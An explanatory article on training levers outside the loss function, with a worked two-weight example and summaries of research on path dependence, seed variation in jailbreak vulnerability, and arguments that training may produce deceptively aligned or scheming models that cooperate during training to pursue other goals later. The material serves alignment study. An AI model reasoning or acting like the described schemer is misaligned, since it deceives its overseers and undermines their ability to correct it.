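# Alignment levers outside the loss function: data order, initialization, architecture, optimizer and early stopping

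## What does it mean to shape a model without changing its loss function?

Alignment levers outside the loss function are training choices that leave the training goal unchanged but may still affect how safely an AI model behaves. A developer chooses the order of the training data, the model's starting parameters, its architecture, the rule that updates its parameters, and when training stops. "Alignment" here means a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, as in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

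Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that most current alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, which only indirectly determines what the model computes. They point out that two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their outputs differently, and so behave differently on new inputs. Something other than the training score then determines which of the two a developer gets.

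### Training in outline

A large language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. The weights determine what the network outputs for any input. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss function, a number computed from the model's outputs on the training data. This number usually measures how little probability the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that came next.

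Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step a computer works out, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. The computer then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets how far. In practice each step uses a small batch of examples, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Most developers use a refinement called Adam, which rescales the step separately for every weight. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) describes Adam as the dominant optimizer for language models, although the developers of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, used a newer one called Muon.

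Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers train the model on up to trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a base model with broad knowledge. A pretraining run is one complete pass through this stage, from the starting weights to the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It includes supervised fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so hardly anyone can repeat a large pretraining run just to check whether a result was due to chance.

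All of this amounts to a procedure with several inputs:

final weights = Train(loss, data, data order, starting weights, architecture, optimizer, stopping time)

The architecture determines which weights exist and how they connect. The starting weights and the order of the data are random choices, usually fixed by a single number called the seed. A neural network's loss has many low points. If exactly one setting of the weights minimised the loss, and training always reached it, the last five inputs would affect little besides how quickly training got there. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) think that researchers have relied too heavily on this picture and have judged optimizers by speed because of it. The architecture fixes which functions a network can express, and the optimizer, the data and the rest of the setup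 narrow these to the ones that training can reach.

### One data point, four models

A model with two weights, a and b, is enough to show the effect. It answers an input (x₁, x₂) with a·x₁ + b·x₂. Its only training example has the input (2,1) and the correct answer 5. With the loss ½(2a + b − 5)², every pair of weights on the line 2a + b = 5 has zero loss. For the input (0,1), which is not in the training data, the model predicts b, and b can take any value on that line.

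If gradient descent starts at a = b = 0, the model's error is −5, and the gradient is the error times the input, or (−10, −5). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the weights to (1, 0.5) and the error to −2.5. The next two steps move the weights to (1.5, 0.75) and (1.75, 0.875). The error halves with each step, and the weights converge to (2, 1). With those weights, the model predicts 1 for the input (0, 1).

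Each of those steps points in the direction (2,1), because the gradient is always a multiple of the only input in the data. The weights therefore travel straight to the nearest point on the zero-loss line. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves more generally that, on a linear problem of this kind with more weights than data points, gradient descent that reaches zero loss ends at the zero-loss solution closest to its starting point, whatever the step size or batch size.

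So the starting point matters. From (0,3) the error is only −2, and the weights again move along (2,1) but stop at (0.8, 3.4), which gives a prediction of 3.4. Earlier training on a single example, "the answer for (0,1) is 3", would have left the weights at exactly (0,3), and fine-tuning always starts from the weights pretraining produced. The starting point can also be chosen deliberately. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) shows how a well-chosen start alone leads gradient descent to the solution with the smallest weights, with no penalty on large weights in the loss.

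The next change is to the optimizer. Sign-based descent uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it moves both weights by the same amount. Starting from zero, a and b rise together until 3a = 5, and training ends at (5/3, 5/3). Qu and colleagues use this method as a simple stand-in for Adam, and prove that on a single data point it converges to the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible. Their proof requires step sizes that shrink towards zero but have an infinite sum. With a fixed step size, the weights would generally jump back and forth across the line. An older lemma in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) covers Adam itself, and its argument gives the same solution here.

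Last, change the architecture by removing the second weight, which amounts to forcing b = 0. Only (2.5, 0) fits the data.

| What the developer chose | Final weights (a, b) | Training loss | Prediction for (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0,0) | (2, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Sign-based descent from (0,0) | (5/3, 5/3) | 0 | 5/3 |
| Gradient descent from (0,3) | (0.8, 3.4) | 0 | 3.4 |
| Gradient descent with b forced to 0 | (2.5, 0) | 0 | 0 |

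The loss does not distinguish between these four models. They differ because of inductive bias, the tendency of a training setup to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, gives the example of someone who logs their energy level for a few days, joins the points with straight lines and extends the outermost lines in both directions. The curve fits the log well but falls forever beyond it, and no amount of extra data would fix that. Similarly, the worry for alignment is that a model could fit its training data well and still respond badly to an unfamiliar request.

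The choice among equal-loss solutions can greatly reduce accuracy on new examples, as Wilson and colleagues showed with a constructed classification problem. One input feature equals the correct label (+1 or −1), two more are always 1 and so carry no information, and each remaining feature occurs in only one training example. The adaptive optimizer AdaGrad, a relative of Adam, gives the first three features equal weight. The model's output on a new example is then proportional to the label plus 2, which is positive for either label, so the model classifies every new example as positive. Plain gradient descent classifies new examples perfectly under mild conditions on the mix of labels. Wilson and colleagues chose the problem to be extreme, and it proves only that the gap can be large.

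This geometry does not carry over to real networks either. Gunasekar and colleagues found that it already fails on linear problems for some other optimizers. The end point can depend on the step size, and it need not be the nearest solution by the optimizer's own measure of distance. For deep networks, nobody has a formula that predicts which solution training will reach, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

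The table omits data order because a single example has no order. We can add a second example, "the answer for (0,1) is 3", and fit each one completely, once, starting from zero. Fitting the old example first leads to (2,1) and then to (2,3), while fitting the new one first leads to (0,3) and then to (0.8, 3.4). The final models differ even though the loss and the data are the same. But if training keeps cycling through the two examples, both orders converge on (1,3), the only point that fits both. Whether large networks keep traces of their training history is the question of path dependence.

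### Strict and borderline levers

A lever is a choice in the training setup that may change how the trained model behaves. A strict lever leaves the loss formula and the set and weighting of training examples unchanged. The changes of optimizer, starting point, architecture and order above are all strict. A borderline lever keeps the stated objective but alters the weighting of examples, a reference term inside the loss, or the gradient itself. The distinction matters because a new training recipe that makes a model safer might also change what training minimises. The changed objective may then explain the whole improvement, and the developer could have got the same result by specifying that objective directly.

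Weight decay is the classic hard case because it looks like a property of the optimizer but can be equivalent to changing the loss. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) restates a known result that, under plain SGD, this produces exactly the same steps as adding an L2 penalty to the loss, which is a term proportional to the sum of the squared weights. In the example above, a decay of 5% per step at a learning rate of 0.1 equals an L2 penalty with coefficient 0.5. Training from zero then settles near (1.82, 0.91), where 2a + b is about 4.55, so the model no longer fits its one data point.

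An L2 penalty and weight decay are no longer equivalent under Adam. When the penalty is part of the loss, Adam rescales its gradient along with the rest, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less. AdamW applies decay separately from the gradient step, which shrinks all weights at the same rate. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that no L2 coefficient can make the two procedures match for optimizers that rescale gradients unequally across weights. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) also warns against treating them as equivalent under SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

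Weight decay is a borderline case under both plain SGD and AdamW. Under plain SGD, it is equivalent to adding an L2 penalty to the loss. Under AdamW, no L2 penalty reproduces it, but it still pulls the weights towards zero at every step, regardless of the data. Loshchilov and Hutter also found that common software implemented the L2 penalty inside Adam and labelled it "weight decay", so the term can refer to different procedures in different papers.

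Sampling easy examples more often is also borderline, because it changes the average loss that training minimises, even though the formula for each example stays the same. Curriculum learning, which presents data from easy to hard, is strict as long as every example appears as often as before. Many curricula break that condition by drawing easy examples more often early on. *CurveRL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, treats curriculum learning as a reweighting of prompts that changes over time. As an example of how reweighting changes the result, if half the data gives the answer for (2,1) as 5 and the other half gives it as 6, training on the squared loss settles around 5.5. If the examples with answer 5 are drawn three times as often as the others, it settles around 5.25.

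Some post-training methods put a second model inside the loss. Direct Preference Optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, scores the model against a frozen copy called the reference model, which discourages it from drifting too far. If a developer replaces that copy with the current model partway through training, the formula stays the same but gives a different value for the same weights. Adding a distance penalty to the two-weight example shows the effect. With a penalty of 5/2 times the squared distance from a reference at (0,0), the minimum of the loss lies at (1, 0.5). Moving the reference to that point shifts the minimum to (1.5, 0.75). If the developer keeps moving the reference this way, the weights end up at (2,1), where they would have gone with no penalty. Frequent updates to the reference can therefore remove the restraint it was meant to provide, so a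 developer who updates it is changing the objective during training.

Gradient masking is subtler. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced masks that depend on the data, so that chosen examples update only a chosen region of the network. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) uses a version of this to remove unwanted knowledge. When an example contains such knowledge, the training program computes all gradients as usual, then zeroes the gradients of the weights the developer means to keep. After training, the developer zeroes the remaining weights, where the unwanted knowledge should have collected.

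Masking is borderline because the mask depends on labels that someone attached to the data. Those labels reflect a judgement about what the model ought not to know, and such judgements normally enter training through the data or the loss. Sign-based descent also distorts the gradient, but it counts as strict because an optimizer applies one rule to all examples. This concern about labels doesn't apply to a mask that blocks the same weight on every example, which just freezes the weight. In the two-weight model, with b starting at zero, such a mask leads to (2.5, 0), as the smaller architecture did.

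Developers routinely filter harmful or duplicated material out of the data before pretraining. Filtering changes the set of examples the model trains on, so it falls outside both categories. It may well work better than any of the levers, which makes it a baseline for judging them.

### Why early stopping is a special case

Early stopping satisfies the strict definition because it leaves the loss formula, the examples and their weighting unchanged. But a model stopped early has not brought the loss down to zero, as all four models in the table had.

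The two-weight example shows how close early stopping comes to a hidden penalty. If gradient descent stops after its first step from zero, the weights are (1, 0.5) and the loss has fallen from 12.5 to 3.125. Full training with an L2 penalty of coefficient 5 ends at the same point. Stopping after two steps matches a weaker penalty, with coefficient 5/3. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) proves a general form of this for linear regression: the weights after any number of steps solve a generalised version of the penalised problem. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) compares early stopping with the L2 penalty along the whole path of training, in the limit of infinitely small steps. The match is in where training ends, not in the route it takes, so early stopping can stay in the strict category even though weight decay under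 SGD cannot.

*Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) distinguishes between the point an optimizer eventually approaches, which is the subject of much of the research on implicit bias, and where it is after a finite number of steps, which is what matters for early stopping. In fine-tuning, the implicit penalty applies to distance from the pretrained model rather than from zero. For example, one step from (0, 3) leads to (0.4, 3.2), which is still close to the starting weights. A model whose harmful fine-tuning is stopped early may therefore look safe because it has learned little, so an experiment has to show that it also learned the intended skill.

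### LoRA and the measures of safety

Many fine-tuning experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. Qu and colleagues write the new matrix as W₀ + α̃BA, where W₀ holds the frozen weights, α̃ is a fixed scaling factor, and B and A are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension, the rank, is small. B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is initially unchanged. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable weights on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. LoRA is a strict lever because it limits which weight changes are possible without altering the loss or the data. Because of this limit, a result obtained with LoRA may not hold when all the weights can change.

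A few terms describe what the levers are supposed to improve. A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request. The harmful response rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. When an attack disguises harmful requests this way, the harmful response rate is called the attack success rate. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code.

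*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weakened refusal from emergent misalignment, which are easy to confuse. A model with weakened refusal complies with harmful requests it would once have declined, while an emergently misaligned model may recommend violence to a user who asked how to make quick money. The paper does not count misbehaviour inside the training domain as emergent misalignment, so a model trained to give bad medical advice does not qualify just by giving more of it. It also measures general capability separately, because a model damaged by fine-tuning can resemble a misaligned one.

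The misalignment rate also depends on how responses are counted. In their benchmark, two judge models score each response from 0 to 100, and a coherent response below 30 counts as misaligned. Refusals of dangerous requests count as good behaviour and stay in the total, but refusals of questions with a reference answer, such as tests for made-up facts, are excluded. A lever that only makes a model refuse more would therefore lower the misalignment rate on dangerous requests without necessarily changing anything else about the model.

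## Why might two models with the same loss differ in safety?

A large network, like the two-weight model, has many solutions that fit the training data about equally well but behave differently on new inputs. Researchers call this problem underspecification. It matters for safety because new inputs may include an opportunity to do damage that never came up in training.

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained on blue shapes of one form and red shapes of another. Colour and form predict the label equally well, so the loss favours neither. Yet when the test shapes have the opposite colours, the network consistently classifies them by colour.

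Early experiments with language models gave evidence that the outcome can also vary from run to run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. Accuracy on ordinary test questions stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on questions that swap subject and object, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor".

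In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found models in several fields, including medical imaging, that tied on standard tests but diverged on stress tests. Juneja and colleagues (2022) showed in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that fine-tuned text classifiers can fall into distinct clusters. Models in one cluster largely ignored word order, while those in another relied on syntax. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found that models with equal pretraining loss performed differently on later tasks depending on their size, the training algorithm and how long training continued after the loss levelled off. These papers measured accuracy, so they show that models with equal scores can behave differently, but not that they differ in refusal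 or misalignment.

### Path dependence

If two runs come out differently, a developer would want to know whether the difference began early in training, and whether anyone could have spotted or changed it then. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training, and describes two extremes. In the table, a circuit is a group of connected units that does one part of the network's task.

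| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Small differences lead to different circuits | Similar setups lead to nearly the same model |
| Early circuits | Survive into the final model | Often give way to more efficient ones |
| Safety check midway through training | Predicts the final model well | May not hold at the end |
| Early intervention | Can have a lasting effect | Mostly washes out |
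| Labs with slightly different recipes | May get models that differ in safety | Get similar models |
| Predicting the result | Requires following the order of learning | Requires only a general measure, such as simplicity |

Hebbar and Hubinger stayed mostly agnostic about whether training is closer to high or low path dependence. High path dependence would make it more useful to steer a model early, or to inspect it while it is still simple enough to understand, but it would also make safety harder to reproduce. They think safety is probably more sensitive than capability to small changes in the training procedure. If so, a second lab could copy a procedure loosely, match the original model's performance and still end up with a less safe model.

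Each row of the table is a separate empirical claim, and Hebbar and Hubinger group them on the unproven assumption that they go together. They also ask whether final models vary along a spectrum or fall into a few stable clusters. If they form clusters, further training will undo a weak intervention, but the effect of one strong enough to push the model into another cluster will last to the end of training. An experimenter who tested only the weak version would wrongly conclude that the lever has no effect.

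A small spread across seeds is also poor evidence that a lever has no effect. In the discussion of the post, one commenter described a small network trained on toy data with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty was switched off after about 100 steps. The network settled on a different decision boundary from the one it reached with no penalty at all, and kept it for at least 5,000 steps. The penalty isn't a strict lever, because it changes the loss while it is on, but both networks were trained on the same loss afterwards. The commenter argued that almost every random start could lead to one outcome while a simple nudge led to another. A second commenter accepted that but would not call it path dependence.

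Another objection in the same discussion was that path dependence is a property of a particular training process, not of the world as a whole. Someone replied in agreement, adding that developers should therefore treat it as something they can influence. Reinforcement learning is probably more path-dependent than ordinary pretraining. Pretraining text is fixed in advance, but in reinforcement learning the model's actions determine what data it gets next, so an early habit can reinforce itself. Hubinger points to reinforcement learning experiments in which runs with identical setups sometimes learned the task and sometimes learned almost nothing.

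Early steering could also fail because of a phase change, an abrupt reorganisation of the network during training. In grokking, for example, a network does poorly on an arithmetic task for a long time and then converges on the exact algorithm. Hebbar and Hubinger sketch a case in which one of two competing features forms early and seems stable, until a later feature destroys both. Any safety property tied to the early feature would disappear with it, even though every earlier check had found that property. They worry especially about general reasoning circuits that might develop late and displace many older ones. A commenter gave the example of induction heads, circuits that continue patterns from earlier in a text. These form at around the same point in training across a range of model sizes, which suggests that at least some structure appears whatever path training takes.

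### Gradient descent as an approximate Bayesian sampler

More evidence for low path dependence comes from comparing training with random search. Mingard and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, looked at the functions a network might end up computing, and estimated two probabilities for each function f:

- P_SGD(f|S), the chance that SGD reaches f when it trains until it makes no errors on the training set S;
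- P_B(f|S), the chance of getting f by drawing random weights repeatedly until a draw makes no errors on S.

The two probabilities correlated closely across several standard networks and datasets, and a tiny fraction of the possible functions dominated both. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD is not the main source of inductive bias. On this view, most of the bias comes from the architecture, which makes random weights far more likely to produce simple functions than complex ones.

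The two-weight model gives an example of such a match. We draw a and b independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If we keep only the draws where 2a + b = 5, the prediction for (0,1) has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.89. If we instead run gradient descent from every draw, each pair of weights moves to the nearest point on the line 2a + b = 5, and the predictions have exactly the same distribution. Changing the optimizer to sign-based descent breaks the match by raising the mean to 5/3.

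Different runs would give different predictions even if SGD matched random sampling perfectly, so variation between runs does not refute the view that SGD acts like a random sampler. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, makes this point about the BERT results and objects to grouping so many properties under "path dependence". Whether a new seed or a slightly different recipe might change the outcome is a separate question from whether it matters that SGD has to build a model step by step. If SGD acts like a random sampler, the steps don't matter, because training ends up where it would have if it could jump straight to a finished model. Evolution is a likely example of a process where the steps do matter, since it has to proceed in small steps and has apparently had trouble producing wheels. Carlsmith guesses that the path also matters in machine learning, and treats the sampling results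 as weak evidence against that.

Two earlier papers reached related results by studying noise in SGD. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant learning rate, which moves towards an optimum and then bounces near it. With suitable settings, the points it visits approximate a Bayesian sample. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) finds a similar correspondence if the noise is equally strong in all directions and constant throughout training. But developers of large models mostly use AdamW, as a commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post noted, and its weight decay probably adds its own bias. The case for low path dependence in large language models is therefore mostly an extrapolation from simpler settings.

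### The argument that training favours deceptive models

Hubinger argues that training tends to produce deceptive models whether path dependence is high or low. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because this helps it pursue some other goal later. The argument starts from four premises:

1. Training will eventually be varied and adversarial enough that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want.
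2. At least three kinds of model could meet that standard. An internally aligned model has the developers' goal as its own. A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what the developers want and do it. A deceptively aligned model has a different long-term goal, and does what they want for the time being.
3. All three behave the same way in training, so the loss cannot distinguish them.
4. The inductive bias of the training process therefore determines which kind comes out.

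Under high path dependence, the kind of model that training produces depends on how easily gradient descent can reach it. Hubinger assumes that a model first picks up proxies, rough goals that correlate with good performance. For instance, agents trained in the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand edge learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. To become internally aligned, a model would have to perfect its proxies before it learned that it was in training. Hubinger considers this order unlikely for a complex goal, because improving a proxy brings diminishing returns and most early progress comes from learning about the world.

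A corrigibly aligned model avoids that problem by replacing its proxies with a pointer to its own knowledge of what the developers want. But the pointer has to be exactly right. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees usually follows its mother, but it will follow a human if it sees one first. Training would have to correct many such near misses one at a time.

In Hubinger's account, the path to a deceptive model is shorter because training only has to extend the model's existing proxies into long-term goals. A model whose goal is to collect gold coins indefinitely, and which knows it is in training, can work out that it should cooperate now and collect coins later. It then performs as well in training as its understanding allows. It would behave the same way in training whatever its long-term goal was, so gradient descent no longer pushes it toward a different one.

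For the case of low path dependence, Hubinger compares the finished models by simplicity and speed. Suppose a model's complexity is the sum of the complexity of its world knowledge, its planning method and its goal. Internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptive models need about the same knowledge and planning ability, so only the goal differs. An internally aligned model has to encode everything the developers want, and a corrigibly aligned one needs an accurate pointer to it. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one. It is slower, though, because it must also reason about why to cooperate. Hubinger doubts that developers could exploit this, since selecting for minimal computation seems to make models worse. In one set of translation experiments, the smallest models that fitted the training data perfectly had the highest error on new data.

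Hubinger admits that the three routes are not the only ones and that real models will be messier. The argument is also weaker for pretraining, where the objective of predicting text is simple. If it holds for later training, more good examples will not solve the problem, because an aligned model and a deceptive one would both perform well on them. If developers catch a model deceiving them, retraining might remove the deception or might teach the model to deceive more carefully. Developers would need to change the inductive bias, or inspect and correct the model's internals before deception arises. The argument is probably the clearest theoretical reason to look for alignment levers outside the loss function, but it does not identify one that works. Changing a training choice at random could just as easily make deception more likely.

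It is unknown how much training would have to change to avoid deceptive models. Hubinger measures any bias towards them in bits, where each bit doubles the odds. If the bias is ten bits, or about 1,000 to 1, a modest intervention might be enough. A bias of 10,000 bits could require a completely different way of training.

### The dispute over counting arguments

Carlsmith uses the narrower term "scheming" for a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that scheming would arise in a somewhat better-than-human model that has coherent goals, understands its own situation, and was trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks. Carlsmith accepts much of Hubinger's concern but finds gaps in the argument. For example, Hubinger's comparison omits a model that pursues reward only within each training episode, which would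 perform just as well. A model would also have to switch to long-term goals through small weight changes that each improve performance.

Scheming's simplicity advantage may also be small. A schemer still has to understand honesty and reward to fake good behaviour, so it saves only the parameters needed to turn those concepts into goals. If a model knows 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any of them. From this, Carlsmith estimates that a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning scheming requires outweighs this saving. If so, scheming would most likely arise from an accident early in training that persists.

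Carlsmith is more persuaded by the number of goals that could motivate scheming. In the strict version of this counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer because more schemers than non-schemers would perform well. Carlsmith compares this to guessing that Bob went to a Chinese restaurant because they outnumber Mexican ones ten to one, when Bob may prefer Mexican food. A large numerical advantage can also disappear quickly. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent could halve the possibilities, 100 extra steps would close the gap. Carlsmith therefore makes a looser argument that, with so many ways to end up with a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to rule it out.

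Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both versions of the counting argument. They point out that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. Yet one network learned four-digit addition from 992 problems out of 100 million, even though almost every function that fits those 992 answers is wrong elsewhere. Training can also reach bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded failure on new data, and produced networks with near-perfect training accuracy but less than 53% accuracy on a test where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary SGD scored 98.5%, although many of these bad solutions lay close to its path. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at 0.1% or less. They also argue that the known biases of neural networks work against scheming, because networks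 favour functions that change gradually, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues.

In the discussion of the essay, defenders of the counting argument replied that the count should cover settings of the weights, not functions. If a network has n bits of weights and computing a function requires fixing k of them, 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ settings compute that function. Simple functions fix fewer bits, so they have far more settings, and this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. It may still favour schemers, because a schemer can have any long-term goal, which leaves more bits free.

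This reply also changes how much Carlsmith's 50 parameters matter. They are a negligible share of the model's capacity, but if training samples functions in proportion to how many weight settings produce them, and each parameter counts as one bit, saving 50 bits multiplies the odds of a schemer by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Any extra machinery for scheming would reduce the odds in the same way, and nobody knows how many bits it takes. So the simplicity argument can support almost any level of concern, depending on how closely training resembles a sampler. Carlsmith explicitly declines to assume that SGD selects models in proportion to their simplicity.

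One later comment cited experiments by Langosco and colleagues (2023) on the coin game. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to correct the agents' habit of going right. Countless strange strategies would also have fitted those episodes, but training did not produce them. The result is evidence against the idea that training usually finds an odd goal. It is much weaker evidence about scheming, because the agents did not understand their own training and so could not fake a goal.

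*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) traces the disagreement to Bertrand's paradox. Draw a random chord in a circle that has an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we pick its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until we specify how to draw the chord. Counting possible goals has the same problem. According to the post, such counts still provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers actually train models.

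The training setup determines how likely each possible neural network is to be produced. Counting the safe and unsafe models that reach the same loss is informative only if the count weights each model by that probability. These weights are the inductive bias, which both sides of the debate over such counts are trying to infer. Experiments can estimate parts of it directly, for instance by measuring how much pretraining runs differ when only the seed changes, or which of several solutions narrow fine-tuning produces.

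## How much do the random seed and the starting weights decide?

The random seed sets the starting weights and the shuffling of the data. If models trained with different seeds differ in safety, the result of a safety test on one model depends partly on luck, even though developers don't expect their choice of seed to matter. The effect of any other lever is then credible only if it is larger than the variation between seeds.

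*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the first study to test this with whole pretraining runs of models that later learned refusal. It used one-billion-parameter models from DataDecide, a public collection of language models trained on 25 data recipes, each a particular choice of source text, filtering and mixing. Each recipe has three pretraining runs that differ only in their seed, which gives 75 base models. Each base model then went through the same safety training twice, with different seeds that changed only the order of the examples, for a total of 150 models.

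Chang and colleagues sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, and used the classifier WildGuard to identify refusals. Each model's refusal profile lists how often each prompt got past its safeguards. Two models with a profile correlation of 1 are weak on the same prompts. Twenty samples give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even identical models would have a measured correlation below 1. To correct for this, the team divided each correlation by √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how closely each model's profile matches between two halves of its samples.

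| What the two models share | Correlation of refusal profiles | A prompt that works at least 9 times in 10 on one also does on the other | A 10–20 point lead of one attack template over another reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The order of the three averages is the same in all 25 recipes. The prompts included 91 attack templates, which are reusable texts that an attacker wraps around a request. The most effective template stayed the same in 67% of model pairs after a new post-training seed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run.

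Much of the 0.779 correlation between models with different data and different runs arises because some templates are strong against every model and some requests are mild. For the 1,212 prompts where they could estimate each template's strength and each request's difficulty, Chang and colleagues subtracted both. The remainder correlated at 0.946 within a run, 0.421 between runs on the same data and 0.365 between recipes. Among the 75 runs, the closest match to a model's profile was its own run every time, and 50 random prompts were enough to find that run 98% of the time.

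The judge's mistakes could explain some of this, since two models from the same run write nearly identical responses and the judge would make the same mistakes on both. To check this, two team members labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. Without the noise correction, the gap between same-run and different-run pairs was 0.156 under their labels and 0.203 under the judge's. The 95% interval for the human figure is wide, from 0.036 to 0.294, but excludes zero.

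The runs seem to differ largely in how strongly each particular prompt triggers refusal. Earlier research had found that refusal depends heavily on one direction in a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. For each prompt, Chang and colleagues replaced the position of a model's activations along its own refusal direction with the value from a model of another run. Replacing this one number per prompt closed about half of the gap between the two models' correlation and that of models from the same run. Using values from the wrong prompts made the match much worse.

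### Repeating a seed does not repeat the run

If the seed controlled these differences, a second run with the same seed would reproduce them. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, with bit-identical starting weights and the same data order. After safety training, models from the three runs correlated at 0.844 on average. For the same data recipe, models from different seeds correlated at 0.814 and models from a single run at 0.985, so repeating the seed closed only about 18% of the gap between those two figures.

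The likely cause is rounding. A graphics processor rounds as it adds numbers, and the order in which it adds them can vary, so two identical calculations can differ in their last digits. In a test with three runs from one seed, nearly all the weight matrices differed after the first step, by a few millionths of their size. After 100 steps the difference was about 2%. By the end of a full pretraining run, the distance between the first repeat's weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between the weights of two runs with different seeds.

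Other networks show the same sensitivity. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025) made small changes to networks at different points in training. Early in training, even extremely small changes reliably sent otherwise identical runs towards different solutions, but this sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that changing a single bit of one starting weight in an image classifier produced about as much variation in final performance as any other source of randomness.

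The seed sets both the starting weights and the data order, so Chang and colleagues also trained two models that each combined the starting weights of one run with the data order of another. Pairs that shared only the starting weights correlated at 0.822, as did pairs that shared only the data order, and pairs that shared neither correlated at 0.823. The intervals are consistent with an effect of less than 0.01 in either direction, but they account only for variation in the choice of prompts. The comparison used only four base models, which introduces an estimated error of around 0.05, so it could have missed a modest effect.

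A large part of a model's behaviour under attack thus depends on its pretraining run, which supports one version of path dependence. But developers can't use this dependence to steer training. Fully deterministic computation would let them reproduce a run, but not predict which seed gives a safer model. The result about data order is also limited to random shuffles. A deliberate order can place a whole kind of data early or late, which a shuffle almost never does.

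### How often a model fails

Correlation doesn't measure the overall level of compliance, so two models' profiles would correlate perfectly even if one model complied twice as often as the other on every prompt. That level depends much more on the data. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in the average attack success rate to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed.

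These shares are uncertain, with an interval of 12% to 70% for the recipe, and their ranking depends on the judge model. With a second judge, Qwen3Guard, the recipe's share falls to 23% and the run's rises to 49%. On harmless prompts, which are used to measure unnecessary refusals, the run accounts for 72% and the recipe for 12%.

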